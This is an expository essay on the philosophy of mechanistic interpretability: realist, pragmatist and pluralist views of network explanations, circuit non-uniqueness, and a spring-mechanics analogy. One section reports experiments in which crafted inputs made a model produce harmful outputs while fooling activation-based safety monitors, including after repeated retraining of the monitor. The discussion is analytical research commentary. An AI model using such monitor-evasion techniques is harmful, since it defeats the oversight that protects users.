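A network performs a fixed calculation when it runs on a given input, so in one sense the run has only one mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone can write this calculation out in full, which proves that the network gives that output for that input. But people learn little from an enormous list of multiplications, so a useful explanation has to leave most of them out. Researchers disagree about whether there is one correct way to do that.

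### An explanation already inside the network

Realists think there is a definite explanation to find. Networks can handle inputs that were not in their training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can do this only if it has learned regularities in that data, and that those regularities leave structure inside it. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of this structure its "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the network's activations at every layer, for a stated set of inputs.

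This standard is stricter than the usual faithfulness scores for circuits, which compare only outputs. Suppose a network adds 1 to its input and then doubles the result. The explanation "it doubles the input and then adds 2" always predicts the right output. But for an input of 3, the network's intermediate value is 4, while the explanation predicts 6, so it isn't explanatorily faithful.

They define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not a larger product built around it. An ontic explanation refers only to real things, so an ontic explanation of why a pen fell off a desk can't involve the ether. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the causes step by step, so "the cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten" doesn't qualify. A falsifiable explanation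 is one that some possible result could prove wrong.

This definition allows a network to have more than one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue separately for uniqueness by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument about science. Putnam held that the successful predictions of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first argue that if a network predicts new data well, its representations probably correspond roughly to things in the world. They then argue that if an explanation predicts the network's activations at every layer, and those activations also respond to interventions as representations should, the explanation probably matches the ur-explanation.

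That is a good reason to take a successful explanation seriously, but it doesn't show that only one can succeed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), the study of small logic networks discussed earlier, found no network with exactly one valid circuit interpretation. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. These counts exclude explanations that differ only in swapping 0 and 1, so they aren't a result of that kind of renaming. If success implied rough truth, many incompatible explanations would all have to be roughly true.

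The argument therefore needs tests that a false explanation would probably fail. Explanatory faithfulness, as defined, is not such a test, because it compares activations only in ordinary runs. Those runs couldn't distinguish the two readings of neurons h and k in the XOR network. Requiring interventions helps, but the flexible maps that matched an algorithm to random language models also passed intervention tests.

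*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a realist who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. The paper doesn't reject realism; a network could have one true algorithm that no experiment so far distinguishes from the alternatives.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a safety guarantee needs a more detailed one. Both can be faithful to the same ur-explanation, so this kind of realism allows many good explanations as long as they don't contradict each other.

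### Two theories of one spring

Méloux and colleagues ask whether a unique explanation is achievable, since physics sometimes lacks one. They give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms posit different underlying entities but predict the same results.

A weight on a spring can illustrate this. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting position, v its velocity, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring. The Lagrangian form describes the weight by its position and velocity, and starts from its kinetic energy minus its potential energy:

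L = ½mv² − ½kx²

The law of motion is that ∂L/∂v changes at a rate equal to ∂L/∂x. For the spring, this means mass times acceleration equals −kx.

The Hamiltonian form describes the weight by its position and its momentum, p, and starts from the total energy:

H = p²/(2m) + ½kx²

It has two laws. Position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p, which is p/m, and momentum changes at the rate −∂H/∂x, which is −kx.

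Suppose the mass is 2, the stiffness is 8, and the weight is at x = 1 with a velocity of 3. In the Lagrangian form, the acceleration is −8 ÷ 2 = −4. In the Hamiltonian form, the momentum is 6 and changes at a rate of −8. The velocity is half the momentum, so it changes at a rate of −4. The two forms give the same acceleration at every moment, so no measurement of the weight's motion can favour either.

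Under the Leibnizian principle, whether velocity is fundamental and momentum derived from it, or the reverse, is an empty question unless some further theory gives the difference observable consequences. The two forms also translate completely into each other, with p = ∂L/∂v and H = pv − L. In the example, L is 5 and pv is 18, so H is 13, which is the total energy. The two forms therefore look like descriptions of one theory. Joshi and colleagues similarly compare the variables that researchers extract from data to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry.

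The renamed gates in the XOR network translate into each other, as the two forms of mechanics do, but the explanations in most disputes about networks don't. When two circuits contain different neurons, a researcher can compare them by removing a neuron that belongs to only one and recording what happens. Méloux and colleagues showed that their explanations passed the same tests, but they didn't show that the explanations agree on every possible experiment. The comparison with mechanics therefore makes choosing between them look more hopeless than it is.

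### Accepting whatever works

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. In the version Méloux and colleagues describe, it doesn't matter if a network has several incompatible explanations, as long as the one we use predicts its behaviour, helps us control it or supports good decisions. They think this resolves the dispute over patching along one direction, because Wu and colleagues defended their method by its ability to predict and control. The pragmatic view clarifies which standard each side was using, but it leaves open whether GPT-2's feed-forward layer carries the order of the names in ordinary runs.

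A strict pragmatist can accept the Leibnizian principle. Joshi and colleagues describe pragmatism as treating two theories as equivalent if they give identical predictions and support identical interventions, even if their accounts of reality differ. The difficulty arises when two theories have matched so far but might still differ on untested predictions or interventions.

Joshi and colleagues warn that undisciplined pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness if researchers claim success on easy tasks and avoid asking whether that success will generalise. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed that researchers choose "proxy" tasks on which success would bring them closer to some ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail at the goal.

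The two Llama probes from the game with a secret bit looked equally useful on conversations with allies, but only one still worked on conversations with rivals. Someone who wants to detect lies therefore has a practical reason to find out what each probe reads.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the same pragmatic view but adds that a test of usefulness still needs a comparison with a random network and an estimate of uncertainty.

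### Several explanations at once

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, challenge the assumption of "One True Decomposition", a single natural way to divide a network into parts. One of their examples is feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, where the researcher's settings affect whether the autoencoder learns fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones. For example, one feature for punctuation might split into separate features for commas and full stops. This seems like a failure only if one expects a single correct list of features.

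Williams and colleagues compare dividing up a network with explanation in biology, where one scientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple event and another may explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real than the other. Explanatory pluralism is the view that understanding something often takes several models, each suited to a different aim. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

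Pluralism removes some apparent conflicts, but only between explanations that can all be true. Méloux and colleagues looked for conflicts that it can't remove. They fixed both what the explanation was for and how it simplified the network. The Llama dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights pose the same problem, since a difference in purpose or level can't explain their disagreement.

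Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest looking for what stays the same when the details change. They cite evidence that individual features can vary between separately trained dictionaries while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. They also cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, although different components carried it out. In such cases, the subspace or the algorithm may be the right level to explain.

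Stability alone isn't enough to choose the level of description, however, because a vague description is often more stable than an informative one, as with the one-step account of the arithmetic network.

Some researchers want a collection of partial explanations, each proved exact for a limited set of inputs. They compare this with software, where engineers can prove that one of a web browser's routines handles memory safely, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash. On this view, several explanations may cover the same inputs, and a formal search for counterexamples should reveal any route missing from an explanation.

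All 85 circuits for the XOR network are exact on its four inputs, yet they conflict, so such a proof needs more than exactness on a set of inputs. It must also specify which interventions the explanation covers, because a swap can rule out a reading that is exact in ordinary runs.

### Doubts about taking networks apart

Other critics doubt that identifying a network's parts and their causal roles is enough to understand or control it. They point to 2024 experiments by Bailey and colleagues on monitors that read a model's activations to catch harmful outputs. The researchers searched for inputs that made the model produce harmful outputs while its activations looked harmless. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. When the researchers repeatedly retrained a monitor on earlier attacks, new attacks evaded it more than 70 times.

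The critics also cite the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues measured in 2023. Some layers of a language model made large direct contributions to its answers about facts, but removing them changed the answers little because later layers compensated. The critics conclude that a network can produce the same behaviour through many internal states and routes. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, a term they also use for the idea that different physical states could produce the same mental state.

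Both results count against explanations such as "this direction carries harmfulness on every input", but they don't show that the search for parts is mistaken. The attacks used different inputs and produced different activations, so the model may have reached its harmful outputs in different ways, each with its own explanation. A monitor that misses some of those ways is incomplete, which is a serious weakness in a safety tool, but the explanation it relies on can still be true where it applies.

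Neuroscientists have also explained redundancy in terms of parts. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which researchers briefly silenced an area on one side of the brain in mice preparing to move. The area's activity was disturbed but quickly returned to its earlier pattern. When the researchers silenced the area on both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. They concluded that the two sides are partly redundant and that either can restore the other. Silencing one side alone would not have shown this, just as removing one attention head can't reveal its backup.

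Hu and colleagues also give an example that supports the critics' caution. Suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that depend on the silenced one, so the immediate disruption doesn't measure what that region itself does. Ablating part of a network can mislead researchers in the same way, by disturbing other parts that depend on it.

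A correct explanation might also be too hard for anyone to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in how networks work, but they offer no argument for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a few interacting parts. By that standard, a circuit with a thousand edges may be exactly right and still give nobody any insight.

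### The same two ablations under each view

The zero and average ablations of component A in the toy network had identical effects, but someone might still explain them differently, saying in one case that A acts only through B and in the other that A supplies the answer itself. None of these researchers discusses such a case, so the table shows what their positions seem to imply.

| Position | Different mechanisms for the two ablations | Possible exception |
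|---|---|---|
| Realist | Wrong, because the rest of the calculation is the same | A new measurement shows that the calculations differ |
| Pragmatist | Pointless, because nobody can use the difference | The difference helps to predict another experiment |
| Pluralist | Wrong, because the network can't work in both ways | The explanations answer different questions and can both be true |
| Critic | A sign that the difference came from the method | Only the outputs match, and the internal activations differ |

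The pluralist's exception allows more than one explanation of an ablation, but it doesn't justify explaining the two ablations differently. On the Colosseum prompt, we can say that the ablation removes 2 units that reach the output directly and 1 that arrives through B, or that it removes the information that distinguishes the two landmarks at the output. Both descriptions are true and they suit different purposes, but each is true of both ablations. A pluralist therefore has no reason to reserve the first for the ablation that uses zero and the second for the one that uses the average.

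A recent proposal by Barbiero and colleagues comes close to the Leibnizian principle. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, if two internal descriptions of a network give the same behaviour but lead to different explanations, the explanations differ because of the researcher's choice of description, not because of the network. Joshi and colleagues worry that researchers will consider only the equivalences that people find natural and overlook structure that affects what the network does.

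The positions differ more over explanations that are real rivals, such as two circuits that pass every test so far. A realist will want another experiment, while a pragmatist may use whichever circuit is more convenient. A pluralist can keep both as partial accounts, but can't accept both as the whole mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one arbitrarily. For the XOR network, that would mean listing all 85 circuits. Readers could then check whether any neuron appears in every one.
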